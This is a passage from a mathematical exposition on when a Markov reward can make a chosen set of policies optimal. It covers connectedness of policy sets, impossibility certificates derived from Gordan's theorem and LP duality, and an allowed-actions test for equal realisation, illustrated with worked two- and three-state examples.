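The length of an improving path can grow exponentially with the number of states. Goenka and colleagues cite a construction by Melekopoglou and Condon with $n$ states and two actions in which one variant of the improvement algorithm visits all $2^n$ policies. The linear program doesn't follow improving paths, so their length doesn't affect its running time.

A short path also always exists if steps may leave the values unchanged. If switching to the action of $\pi^*$ had a negative gain in every state where $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ differ, then by the formula $\pi^*$ would be worse than $\pi$ from each of those states, which is impossible for an optimal policy. So in at least one of those states, switching to the action of $\pi^*$ doesn't lower any value. Repeating this turns $\pi$ into $\pi^*$ in at most $|S|$ changes. Because the path leads to one chosen optimal policy, a proof that uses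 it doesn't need to treat ties separately.

### Rewards lost and constraints saved

The program drops most of the original problem's constraints but allows exactly the same rewards. Every fringe policy is unacceptable, so a reward that ranks all unacceptable policies below the acceptable ones also ranks the fringe policies below them. Dropping constraints could allow extra rewards, but the theorem shows that it doesn't. The program therefore finds a valid reward whenever one exists.

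The theorem also covers Algorithm 1, whose constraints give every acceptable policy a higher start-state value than every policy in the fringe, and hence than every unacceptable policy. One of the acceptable policies is optimal from every state. Since the acceptable policies all have the same start-state value, they all have the optimal one, as the equal condition requires.

How much work this avoids depends on the size of the fringe, which has at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ members per acceptable policy. With 4 states and 3 actions, the default size in the experiments of Abel and colleagues, that is 8 per policy. For ten acceptable policies the bound is 80, but only 71 policies are unacceptable, so checking only the fringe may avoid no work. With 40 states and 3 actions, ten acceptable policies have at most 800 fringe policies, out of about $1.2\times10^{19}$ unacceptable ones.

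The fringe can also be smaller than the bound. In the two-state world, the bound for $\{\pi_{11},\pi_{12}\}$ is 4, but the fringe has only 2 members, because the acceptable policies are neighbours of each other.

### Acceptable sets have to be connected

The proof also gives a necessary condition that Alice can check before she computes any visitation vectors. It uses a graph with one node per policy and an edge between any two policies that differ in exactly one state. If some reward separates the acceptable set from the rest, each acceptable policy has a path to $\pi^*$ that stays inside the set. The set is therefore connected, because any two acceptable policies are linked through $\pi^*$. By the short-path argument, getting from one to the other takes at most $2|S|$ changes.

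If Alice's list forms two or more disconnected pieces of the graph, the answer is $\bot$. The graph depends only on the states and actions, so this holds for every transition function, discount factor and start state.

In the two-state world the graph is a square, with $\pi_{12}$ opposite $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{11}$ opposite $\pi_{22}$. Of the 15 possible acceptable sets, only the two opposite pairs are disconnected, and the other 13 all have a range realisation. In larger environments, no reward separates some connected sets, so connectedness doesn't guarantee that a suitable reward exists. Short lists of acceptable policies are often disconnected. In the textbook grid, each policy has 27 neighbours among the 262,143 others, so if Alice picks two policies at random, the chance that they are connected is about 1 in 9,700.

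Similarly, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) prove in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* that the randomised policies whose value is at least some given level always form a connected set. They work with long-run average reward, assume that every policy keeps visiting all states without a fixed period, and remark that the result extends to discounting. Their path between two policies changes the visit frequencies linearly, so the value also changes linearly and never drops below the lower of the two policies' values. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) also proves that there is a continuous path from every randomised policy to an optimal one along which the value never falls.

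The path that Zeng and colleagues construct is the same for every reward. Deterministic policies have no such path. For example, the two shortest routes from $\pi_{12}$ to $\pi_{21}$ go through $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$. If $a_1$ gives a reward of 1 in both states and $a_2$ gives 0, the endpoints have values 5.26 and 4.74, and only the route through $\pi_{11}$ never falls below the lower endpoint value. If the rewards are swapped, only the route through $\pi_{22}$ has this property.

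### Always moving in the same direction

Abel and colleagues give an example of a task that no Markov reward can express. An agent in a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is, and the state records only its position. The acceptable set has four policies: always left, always up, always right and always down. They explain that no reward works because the values of similar policies have to be correlated. Connectedness gives a short proof. Any two of the four policies differ in every cell, so in a grid with more than one cell, no two of them differ in only one state and the set is not connected. In a grid with nine cells, Alice would have to accept at least eight more policies to connect "always up" with "always right", such as policies that move up in some cells and right in others.

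This result applies only to the list of four policies, and Alice can sometimes describe the same behaviour with a longer list that does have a reward. Suppose moves never fail, an agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is, and the agent always starts in the same cell. An agent that always moves up then visits only the start and the cells directly above it, so the actions its policy picks elsewhere don't affect its behaviour. Alice could accept every policy that keeps to one direction in the cells it visits.

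A Markov reward realises this longer list because the direction the agent has been going can be inferred from its position. The reward gives 1 for any action in the start cell, 1 for moving up in the cells directly above it, 1 for moving right in the cells directly to its right, and so on for the other two directions, with 0 for everything else. Acceptable policies receive 1 at every step, and every other policy receives 0 at least once.

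If moves can slip so that every policy may reach every cell, the direction can no longer be inferred from position, and there are no harmless variants to add to the four policies. The robot that may circle a block in either direction has the same problem even when its moves never fail. Both directions pass through the same cells and require different actions in all of them, so the clockwise and counterclockwise policies stay disconnected.

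### Changing the dynamics or the discount

Abel and colleagues state in Proposition 4.2 that Alice can't always rescue an impossible task by changing the environment as well as the reward. For some tasks no combination of a transition function and a reward works, and for some no combination of a discount factor and a reward works. Their proof is the assertion that $\{\pi_{12},\pi_{21}\}$ fails for all transition functions and all discount factors.

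The missing argument is that the set is disconnected, because its two policies differ in both states and it contains no policy in between. This proves something stronger than the proposition, since Alice would fail even if she could choose the transition function, discount factor, start state and reward together.

Abel and colleagues add that such examples "likely exist" whenever there is more than one state and more than one action. They do, because any two policies that differ in at least two states form a disconnected set. Abel and Ho claim informally that every finite environment has an impossible acceptable set. This fails with a single state, but it therefore holds whenever there are at least two states and two actions.

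## How does the procedure prove that no reward exists?

A disconnected list of acceptable policies never has a suitable reward, and some connected lists don't have one either. When no suitable reward exists, Algorithm 1 returns only the symbol $\bot$, so Alice has to trust the solver. The same linear program can also give her weights on policies that prove no such reward exists. These weights are called an impossibility certificate, and she can check them using only multiplication and addition.

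### Inequalities that cancel

Take the acceptable set $\{\pi_{12},\pi_{21}\}$ in the two-state world. Abel and colleagues compare it to the logical function XOR, because each acceptable policy takes each action in exactly one state. A suitable reward would have to put $\pi_{12}$ above $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{21}$ above $\pi_{22}$. Subtracting visitation vectors turns these two demands into

$$4.737\,[R(s_1,a_2)-R(s_1,a_1)]>0,\qquad 4.737\,[R(s_1,a_1)-R(s_1,a_2)]>0.$$

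The two left-hand sides add up to zero for every reward, and two positive numbers cannot do that. So no reward works.

Abel and colleagues explain the failure by saying that any reward making $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ optimal also makes the other two policies optimal. That rules out equal realisation but not range realisation, in which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as they all beat the others. The cancelling inequalities rule out range realisation too.

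Paul Gordan proved in 1873 that a finite system of such inequalities can fail only in this way. Let $v_1,\dots,v_m$ be the known difference vectors, one for each comparison the reward has to respect. Gordan's theorem states that exactly one of the following holds:

- Some reward $R$ satisfies $R\cdot v_k>0$ for every $k$.
- Some weights $y_k\geq 0$, not all zero, satisfy $\sum_k y_k v_k=0$.

*Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) covers several results of this form, known as theorems of the alternative. The easy direction is showing that the two statements cannot both hold. If they did, multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding the results would give a positive number on one side and $R\cdot 0=0$ on the other.

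The harder part is showing that at least one of them holds. *The dual of the space of interactions in neural network models* (2015) proves this by induction, removing one unknown at a time. A short geometric proof also works. Let $z$ be the weighted average of the vectors $v_k$ that is closest to the origin. If $z=0$, its weights are the $y_k$. If $z\neq 0$, moving a little from $z$ towards any $v_k$ cannot bring us closer to the origin, so $z\cdot(v_k-z)\geq 0$. Therefore $z\cdot v_k\geq z\cdot z>0$ for every $k$, and $z$ is a reward that works.

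For the acceptable set $\{\pi_{11}\}$, this construction gives rewards of about 2.36 and $-2.36$ for the two actions in $s_0$, and 2.62 and $-2.62$ in $s_1$. For the XOR set, the closest average is the origin itself. *A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting* (2011) gives the theorem in the same geometric form, in which either all the points lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin, or the origin is one of their weighted averages.

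### From comparisons to mixtures of policies

For range realisation, each comparison pairs an acceptable policy $\pi_g$ with an unacceptable policy $\pi_b$, and its difference vector is $\rho^{\pi_g}-\rho^{\pi_b}$. Suppose that weights $y_{gb}$ make these vectors cancel, and divide the weights by their total so that they sum to 1. Let $\alpha_g$ be the total weight of the comparisons that involve $\pi_g$, and let $\beta_b$ be the total for $\pi_b$. Moving the unacceptable policies to the other side gives

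$$\sum_{g}\alpha_g\,\rho^{\pi_g}=\sum_{b}\beta_b\,\rho^{\pi_b}.$$

The $\alpha_g$ sum to 1, and so do the $\beta_b$, so each side is a weighted average, or mixture, of visitation vectors. Conversely, if two such mixtures are equal, the weights $y_{gb}=\alpha_g\beta_b$ make the comparisons cancel. So no Markov reward realises the acceptable set in the range sense if and only if some mixture of acceptable visitation vectors equals some mixture of unacceptable ones.

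Miura states this condition as Proposition 2: a reward and a threshold that separate the good policies from the bad exist if and only if the convex hulls of the two sets of visitation vectors do not meet. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their mixtures. Miura takes the result from Mangasarian's *Linear and Nonlinear Separation of Patterns by Linear Programming* (1965), which represents patterns as points in space and uses linear programming to find a plane with one kind of pattern on each side. For Alice, the points are the policies' visitation vectors, the reward sets the direction of the plane, and the threshold sets its position. *A Note on Pattern Separation* describes a linear program that also handles overlapping sets, by finding the plane with the smallest maximum error.

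Miura leaves an algorithm for checking the condition to future work. In Alice's problem, the linear program already checks it. The unacceptable side of a certificate needs only fringe policies. A reward that satisfies the fringe comparisons satisfies all the others, so if no reward works, no reward can satisfy all the fringe comparisons. Applying Gordan's theorem to those comparisons then gives a certificate in which every unacceptable policy outside the fringe has weight zero.

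This shortcut requires every unlisted policy to count as bad. In Miura's version, some policies can stay unjudged, and the fringe may include some of them. Suppose $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ are good, only $\pi_{12}$ is bad, and $\pi_{21}$ is unjudged. A reward of $-1$ for $a_1$ in $s_0$, $-1$ for $a_2$ in $s_1$ and 0 otherwise gives $\pi_{11}$ a value of $-5.26$, $\pi_{22}$ a value of $-4.74$ and $\pi_{12}$ a value of $-10$. The good policies form a disconnected set, yet a reward exists because $\pi_{21}$ is allowed to score higher than all of them.

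A certificate also never needs more than $|S|(|A|-1)+2$ policies, which for the textbook grid is 29 out of 262,144. This follows from a theorem of Constantin Carathéodory, cited by Von Stengel. If a system of linear equations has a solution in non-negative numbers, it has one that uses only linearly independent columns. In Alice's system, each column belongs to one policy. All visitation vectors satisfy the same $|S|$ flow equations, so they vary in at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent directions, which gives the bound.

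### Two lotteries with the same score

A certificate defines two lotteries over policies. In the first, the agent starts with an acceptable policy drawn with probabilities $\alpha_g$ and follows it forever. In the second, the policy is drawn from the unacceptable ones with probabilities $\beta_b$. Both lotteries produce the same expected discounted number of visits to every state-action pair, so every Markov reward gives them the same expected value. A reward that scored every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one would give the first lottery a higher expected value, so no such Markov reward exists.

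For the XOR set, both lotteries are fair coin flips:

$$\tfrac12\rho^{\pi_{12}}+\tfrac12\rho^{\pi_{21}}=(2.632,\,2.632,\,2.368,\,2.368)=\tfrac12\rho^{\pi_{11}}+\tfrac12\rho^{\pi_{22}}.$$

An observer could tell these lotteries apart after two steps, because an agent from the acceptable lottery always switches actions, while an agent from the unacceptable lottery always repeats its action. A reward that depended on the previous action could therefore separate them, but a Markov reward cannot, because the two lotteries produce each action equally often in each state.

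There is also a single randomised policy with the same visitation vector. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard way to recover a policy from its visits, which is to choose each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the state's total weight. Here this means flipping a fair coin at every step. A Markov reward gives the same score to an agent that always switches, an agent that always repeats and an agent that chooses afresh each time, provided each uses the right starting probabilities.

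The weights change with the environment. In the earlier variant where $a_1$ fails in $s_0$ with probability 0.2, policies that take $a_1$ there have state weights of $250/43$ and $180/43$ instead of $100/19$ and $90/19$. The half-half mixtures of $\{\pi_{12},\pi_{21}\}$ and $\{\pi_{11},\pi_{22}\}$ are no longer equal, but mixtures in the proportion 43 to 38 are:

| | $(s_0,a_1)$ | $(s_0,a_2)$ | $(s_1,a_1)$ | $(s_1,a_2)$ |
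|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 times $\pi_{12}$ | 250 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| 38 times $\pi_{21}$ | 0 | 200 | 180 | 0 |
| **Acceptable total** | 250 | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| 43 times $\pi_{11}$ | 250 | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| 38 times $\pi_{22}$ | 0 | 200 | 0 | 180 |
| **Unacceptable total** | 250 | 200 | 180 | 180 |

A lemma in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) implies that whole-number weights always exist when the entries of the visitation vectors are fractions. Readers can check the vectors by substituting them into the flow equations, which is easier than solving the equations.

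### Where the weights come from

Every linear program has a dual, which is another linear program with one unknown weight for each constraint of the original. If the original maximises, the dual minimises, and any weights that satisfy the dual's constraints give an upper bound on the original's best value. By the duality theorem, the two programs have the same best value if both have solutions. Most solvers solve both together, so Alice gets the weights with little extra computation.

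The range program with a threshold has one constraint for each acceptable policy and one for each fringe policy. The weights on these constraints are the $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_f$ of a certificate, so no conversion from weights on pairs is needed.

With rewards between $-1$ and 1, the dual has a simple meaning. Pick any acceptable mixture and any fringe mixture, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between their visitation vectors. If a reward $R$ achieves a margin $\epsilon$ in every comparison, it achieves at least $\epsilon$ on average, so

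$$\epsilon\;\leq\;R\cdot\Delta\;\leq\;\sum_{s,a}|\Delta(s,a)|.$$

The last sum is a distance between the two mixtures. By duality, the largest possible margin equals the smallest such distance. For $\{\pi_{11}\}$, the closest fringe mixture puts all its weight on $\pi_{12}$, and the distance is $4.737+4.737=9.474$, the best margin found earlier. For the XOR set, the smallest distance is zero.

The equality is also an instance of John von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games. One player picks a reward within the bounds to maximize the gap between the values of an acceptable policy and a fringe policy, and the other picks the two policies to minimize it. Von Stengel shows that Gordan's theorem and the minimax theorem can each be used to prove the other. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) derives the same kind of equality for a single pair of policies in tasks of fixed length,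 where the largest gap that bounded losses can create between the policies equals the distance between their visit frequencies.

The inequality helps with rounding. If a solver returns weights for which the two mixtures differ by a total of $10^{-9}$, the weights prove that no reward between $-1$ and 1 has a margin above $10^{-9}$, even though we can't claim that the mixtures are equal. *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins* (2014) refines Gordan's theorem to cover such cases. For any $t\geq 0$, either some reward vector of Euclidean length at most 1 has a margin above $t$ in every comparison, or some weighted average of the difference vectors has Euclidean length at most $t$.

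The Dutch book theorem, which Bruno de Finetti published in 1931, is a similar result about betting. Mundici (2021) proves it in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates*. A bookmaker's odds are inconsistent if a competitor can choose stakes that make money whatever happens. If no such stakes exist, some set of probabilities for the outcomes gives every bet an average gain of zero. Alice's rewards correspond to the stakes, and each pair of an acceptable and an unacceptable policy corresponds to an outcome. She wants to gain in every outcome, and a certificate is a set of probabilities under which her average gain is zero whatever rewards she chooses.

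### A state the agent never reaches

The shortest certificates have one policy on each side. Suppose we change the two-state world so that both actions in $s_0$ leave the agent in $s_0$. It then never sees $s_1$, and the visitation vectors are

$$\rho^{\pi_{11}}=\rho^{\pi_{12}}=(10,0,0,0),\qquad \rho^{\pi_{21}}=\rho^{\pi_{22}}=(0,10,0,0).$$

Abel and colleagues use an environment of this kind to show that no reward realises the acceptable set $\{\pi_{21}\}$. The certificate puts weight 1 on each of $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$. If Alice adds $\pi_{22}$ to her list, a reward of 1 for $a_2$ in $s_0$ realises the larger set.

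If only one side of a certificate has a single policy, the cause is still an unreached state. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the visitation vectors of deterministic policies are exactly the corners of the set of all visitation vectors. A corner is never a mixture of other points, so if a deterministic policy is the only policy on one side, every policy with positive weight on the other side must have the same vector. Deterministic policies with the same vector agree in every state they reach, so they can differ only in states they don't reach.

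This settles some lists without computation. When there are at least two actions, a list with one policy has a reward exactly when that policy reaches every state with positive probability. If every policy reaches every state, then any list that leaves out exactly one policy also has a reward in the range sense. In these environments, a certificate needs at least two policies on each side, as in the XOR example.

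### A connected list that still fails

In one example, the agent cycles through three states, $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, in that order, whichever action it takes. There are two actions and the discount factor is again 0.9, so the discounted weights of the states are 3.690, 3.321 and 2.989. The label 121 denotes the policy that takes $a_1$ in $s_0$, $a_2$ in $s_1$ and $a_1$ in $s_2$, and the other seven policies are named in the same way.

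Suppose Alice accepts 111, 112, 122 and 222. Each policy differs from the next in one state, so the set is connected. The unacceptable policies are connected in the same way, in the order 121, 221, 211, 212. The unacceptable set must also be connected for a separating reward to exist, because reversing the reward's sign gives the unacceptable policies the higher values, and the higher-valued set must always be connected.

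Still, no reward works. The policies 111 and 222 take opposite actions in every state, and so do 121 and 212. Averaging either pair gives each action half of each state's weight:

$$\tfrac12\left(\rho^{111}+\rho^{222}\right)=(1.845,\,1.845,\,1.661,\,1.661,\,1.494,\,1.494)=\tfrac12\left(\rho^{121}+\rho^{212}\right).$$

Both 121 and 212 are on the fringe. Alice's demands conflict in $s_1$. The reward for $a_1$ there must be higher than the reward for $a_2$ for 111 to beat 121, but lower for 222 to beat 212. The list links the two demands through policies that change the action in $s_2$ first, then in $s_1$, then in $s_0$, and checking connectedness alone does not reveal the reversal.

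The three-state cycle has 255 possible acceptable sets, of which 167 are connected but only 103 have a range realisation. If we also require the unacceptable policies to be connected or absent, 127 sets remain. Of these, 24 have no range realisation, and they all have the same shape as Alice's list: four policies in a row that change the action in each of the three states once. In this example, the two connectedness checks therefore miss few failures, and a certificate identifies the rest.

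### The independence axiom

Miura suggests that acceptable sets with no scalar reward violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. In that theory, a person ranks lotteries as well as sure outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking amounts to maximising the average of some number assigned to each outcome exactly when it satisfies four axioms, one of which is independence. Bowling and colleagues explain that, under independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.

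Suppose that Alice ranks lotteries over policies in the XOR example and obeys the independence axiom. She prefers $\pi_{12}$ to $\pi_{11}$, so she must prefer a coin flip between $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ to one between $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{21}$. She also prefers $\pi_{21}$ to $\pi_{22}$, so she must prefer that second coin flip to one between $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$. She therefore prefers the coin flip between the two acceptable policies to the one between the two unacceptable policies, although both produce the same discounted visits. If she cares only about those visits, she should be indifferent between the two, so her list conflicts with independence. The same reasoning applies to any certificate.

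But Alice may care about more than visits. She can assign utility 1 to $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ and 0 to the other two, and rank every lottery by its average utility. This ranking satisfies all four axioms, including independence. Miura's suggestion therefore holds only if the visitation vector counts as the whole outcome.

Bowling and colleagues, who start from preferences over histories, explain the failure differently. They add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, to the usual four. It requires that putting the same first step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which may depend on that step. The XOR task violates this axiom because Alice prefers $a_2$ in $s_1$ after $a_1$ in $s_0$, but prefers $a_1$ in $s_1$ after $a_2$ in $s_0$. Multiplying the same underlying preference by two non-negative factors cannot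 produce opposite preferences. Bowling and colleagues mention only one of the two first steps, but the contradiction needs both.

A reward that depended on the whole history could express the XOR task, but it could not separate $\pi_{21}$ from $\pi_{22}$ in the unreachable-state example, because those two policies produce identical histories.

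## When can all acceptable policies be made exactly equally good?

Under range realisation, if Bob maximises perfectly, he chooses only the best policies on Alice's list. If Alice is indifferent among the listed policies, she may want equal realisation instead, the condition in Algorithm 1 that requires them all to have the optimal value.

Abel and colleagues treat the equal condition as canonical because it fits naturally into policy orderings, which can require two policies to tie or one to beat another. But a policy ordering can also leave policies unranked, so it can express range realisation just as well by placing every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one and leaving the acceptable ones unranked among themselves. A better argument for the equal condition is that it extends the usual idea of a task from a single optimal policy to a set of optimal policies.

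### Three policies that cannot tie

Some acceptable sets have a range realisation but no equal realisation (Proposition 3.1 of the 2021 paper). The example is the two-state world with the acceptable set $\{\pi_{11},\pi_{12},\pi_{21}\}$, which leaves out only the policy that always takes $a_2$.

The earlier reward of 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$ in both states is a range realisation. The acceptable policies have values of 10, 5.263 and 4.737, and $\pi_{22}$ has a value of 0. According to the printed proof, every acceptable policy gets at least half the maximum value, which would be 5 here. $\pi_{21}$ gets only 4.737 because it earns its first reward one step late, but the proposition only requires its value to be higher than that of $\pi_{22}$.

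Now suppose the three acceptable policies, $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, must have equal value. Since $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{12}$ differ only in $s_1$, they tie only if both actions yield the same reward there. Likewise, $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{21}$ tie only if both actions yield the same reward in $s_0$. But then the choice of action never matters, so $\pi_{22}$ has the same value as the others.

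The argument works only if $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ all have the same value. Abel and colleagues write in their appendix that any reward that gives $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ the same value also gives $\pi_{22}$ that value. This is false. For example, a reward of 0.9 for $a_1$ in $s_0$, 1 for $a_1$ in $s_1$ and 0 for $a_2$ gives $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ a value of 4.737 each, but gives $\pi_{11}$ 9.474 and $\pi_{22}$ 0. The proposition still holds, because equal realisation requires all three policies to tie.

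Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, found the same obstacle in a different two-state environment, where the action determines the next state, the agent starts in each state with probability one half, and the discount factor is 0.5. They wrote software to compute which orderings of the four deterministic policies a reward can produce, and found that any reward that makes three of the policies equally good makes the fourth equally good too.

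### Certificates with negative weights

In the two-state world, one equation between visitation vectors proves that the three policies cannot tie above $\pi_{22}$:

$$\rho^{\pi_{22}}=\rho^{\pi_{12}}+\rho^{\pi_{21}}-\rho^{\pi_{11}}.$$

If the three acceptable policies all have value $v$, then $\pi_{22}$ also has value $v+v-v=v$. The equation does not rule out a range realisation, where the three values may differ. For example, with a reward of 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$, the equation becomes $0=5.263+4.737-10$.

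In general, no Markov reward realises an acceptable set in the equal sense if and only if there are weights with

$$\sum_g\alpha_g\,\rho^{\pi_g}=\sum_b\beta_b\,\rho^{\pi_b},\qquad \sum_g\alpha_g=\sum_b\beta_b=1,\qquad \beta_b\geq 0.$$

The only difference from a range certificate is that the weights $\alpha_g$ on acceptable policies may be negative. Such weights rule out a reward because, if the acceptable policies tied at $v$ and all others were worse, the two sides could not be equal. The left side would have value $v$, since its weights sum to 1, while the right side would be an average of values below $v$.

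The converse follows from Gordan's theorem. The acceptable policies are equally good if and only if the reward vector is perpendicular to every difference between two acceptable visitation vectors. For such a reward, only the part of each comparison vector that is perpendicular to these differences affects the comparison. If no such reward satisfies all the strict inequalities, Gordan's theorem gives non-negative weights that make the perpendicular parts cancel. The weighted sum of the full comparison vectors is then a combination of differences between acceptable visitation vectors. After these differences are moved to the acceptable side, the weights on the acceptable policies still sum to 1, though some may be negative.

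The weights are less simple when actions affect which state comes next. In the environment of Skalse, Howe and colleagues, let $a_1$ lead to $s_0$ and $a_2$ to $s_1$. The vector of $\pi_{22}$ is then 1.5 times that of $\pi_{12}$, plus 0.5 times that of $\pi_{21}$, minus that of $\pi_{11}$. These weights also sum to 1, so if the other three policies tie, $\pi_{22}$ ties with them.

### A test with allowed actions

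*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes, without using visitation vectors, which sets of policies can be optimal. If each state $s$ has a non-empty set $o(s)$ of allowed actions, then the policies that take only allowed actions are the full set of optimal policies for some reward. Every full set of optimal policies has this form.

This is correct for policies that are optimal from every state. However, Skalse and Abate define an optimal policy by its expected value at the start, and under that definition their test rejects some sets that do have a reward. In the earlier example of two rooms, each with a button worth 1, four policies are optimal from the start, because it doesn't matter what a policy would do in the room it never enters. Some ignore the left button and others ignore the right one, so both actions would have to be allowed in both rooms.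 But then a policy that goes left and ignores the button would also be allowed.

The repair is to count only the states that a policy reaches from the start with positive probability. An acceptable set has an equal realisation if and only if there are non-empty sets $o(s)$ such that

$$\pi\in\Pi_G\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \pi(s)\in o(s)\ \text{ for every state } s \text{ that } \pi \text{ reaches}.$$

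In the example, Alice allows both directions at the start and only pressing in each room, which gives exactly the four optimal policies.

Suppose first that such sets $o(s)$ exist. Let the reward be 0 for allowed actions and $-1$ for all others, as Skalse and Abate do in their proof. An acceptable policy takes only allowed actions in the states it reaches, so its value is 0, the highest possible. An unacceptable policy takes a disallowed action in some state it reaches. That state has positive discounted weight, so the policy's value is negative.

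For the other direction, suppose a reward $R$ realises $\Pi_G$ in the equal sense, so the acceptable policies are exactly those with the optimal start-state value. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that is optimal from every state, and let $o(s)$ contain the actions whose gain over $\pi^*$ in $s$ is zero. By the earlier formula for the difference between two policies, known as the performance difference lemma (Kakade and Langford, 2002), $V^{\pi}(s_0)-V^{\pi^*}(s_0)$ is the sum of the gains of $\pi$'s actions over $\pi^*$, each weighted by $d^{\pi}(s)$. No action has a positive gain over $\pi^*$, so every term is zero or negative. The sum is therefore zero exactly when $\pi$ takes an action from $o(s)$ in every state it reaches, meaning every state with $d^{\pi}(s)>0$.

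A similar restriction appears in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023), which replaces rewards with preferences over outcomes. Under its assumptions, a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses only optimal actions after every history that can occur.

The original version of the test also covers policies that choose at random, provided they choose only among allowed actions. Skalse and Abate conclude that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. If that policy is optimal, all three actions are allowed, so always playing rock is optimal too.

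### Deciding without a linear program

For each state, Alice finds the allowed actions by collecting those that the acceptable policies on her list take there, counting only the policies that reach the state. Any reward that makes her whole list optimal must make all of these actions optimal. So if a fringe policy takes only allowed actions in the states it reaches, it is also optimal, and the answer is $\bot$.

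If every fringe policy takes a disallowed action in some state it reaches, the reward of 0 and $-1$ works. It gives every acceptable policy a value of 0 and every fringe policy a negative value, and by the fringe theorem all other unacceptable policies also have negative values. Alice can allow every action in a state that no acceptable policy reaches, because an agent reaches it only after taking a disallowed action elsewhere.

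This takes polynomial time and involves no rounding. Alice needs the transition probabilities only to find out which states each policy reaches, so the answer stays the same if she changes the discount factor, or if she changes the probabilities while keeping the same transitions possible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related result, that the discount rate has no effect on which sets of policies can be optimal. In the earlier example of a room at least 200 steps away, a linear program with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ could wrongly return $\bot$, but the allowed-actions test gives the right answer for equal realisation at any distance.

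The linear program is still useful if Alice wants a large margin between acceptable and unacceptable policies. If a wrong action leads to a state that no acceptable policy reaches, the reward above may penalise that action only once. A reward that also penalises every later step in that state gives a larger margin.

The same idea applies to Miura's basic version of the problem, in which good policies must be optimal, bad ones must not be, and the rest may be either. A suitable reward exists exactly when every bad policy reaches some state where it takes an action that no good policy reaching that state takes. If $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ are good and only $\pi_{12}$ is bad, the good policies between them use both actions in both states, so any reward that makes them optimal also makes $\pi_{12}$ optimal. No suitable reward exists here, although one did for the range version of this example.

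### How few sets qualify

If every policy reaches every state, Alice can test her list by counting the distinct actions that its policies take in each state and multiplying the counts. The list has an equal realisation exactly when the product equals the number of policies in it. For $\{\pi_{11},\pi_{12},\pi_{21}\}$, the product is $2\times 2=4$ but the list has three policies, so it has no equal realisation. For $\{\pi_{11},\pi_{12}\}$, the product is $1\times 2=2$ and the list has two policies, so it has an equal realisation.

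The two-state world has three non-empty sets of actions for each state, so $3\times 3=9$ of the 15 possible acceptable sets have an equal realisation, while 13 have a range realisation. The four sets with a range realisation but no equal realisation are the sets of three policies. In the three-state cycle, 27 of the 255 sets have an equal realisation and 103 have a range realisation.

These counts have a geometric meaning. The visitation vectors of all policies, including randomised ones, fill a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* notes that in tasks of fixed length, the optimal vectors always form a face of such a polytope, which can be a corner, an edge, a higher-dimensional side or the whole polytope. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* proves that each face consists of the vectors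 that are zero at certain state-action pairs. If every policy reaches every state, different choices of allowed actions give different faces.

In the two-state world, the polytope is a rectangle with the four deterministic policies at its corners. Its faces are the four corners, the four edges and the whole rectangle, which gives the nine sets. A straight line can separate one corner from the other three, so three policies can have a range realisation. But no reward can make three policies exactly equally good and better than the fourth, because no face has exactly three corners.

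With 4 states and 3 actions, there are 81 deterministic policies and $2^{81}-1\approx 2.4\times 10^{24}$ possible acceptable sets. Each state has seven non-empty sets of actions. If every policy reaches every state, only $7^4=2{,}401$ of the possible acceptable sets have an equal realisation, about one in $10^{21}$.

That fraction exaggerates the difficulty for a designer who writes a short list, because most of the $2.4\times 10^{24}$ sets contain around 40 policies. For short lists in the same environment, the counts are:

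| Policies on the list | Possible lists | Lists with an equal realisation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 81 | 100% |
| 2 | 3,240 | 324 | 10% |
| 3 | 85,320 | 108 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 1,663,740 | 486 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 25,621,596 | 0 | 0% |

No list of five policies works, because five is not a product of numbers between 1 and 3.

For lists of two policies, the equal and range conditions agree. Two policies form a connected set only if they differ in one state, and then a reward can make them tie above all the others. The conditions differ for lists of three. Such a list has an equal realisation only if its policies differ only in one state and together use all three actions there. A range realisation also exists when two of the policies each differ from the third in one state, and those two states are different, as in the example for Proposition 3.1. There are 1,944 lists of this second kind,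 18 times as many as the 108 with an equal realisation.

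## How does the method extend to orderings of policies?

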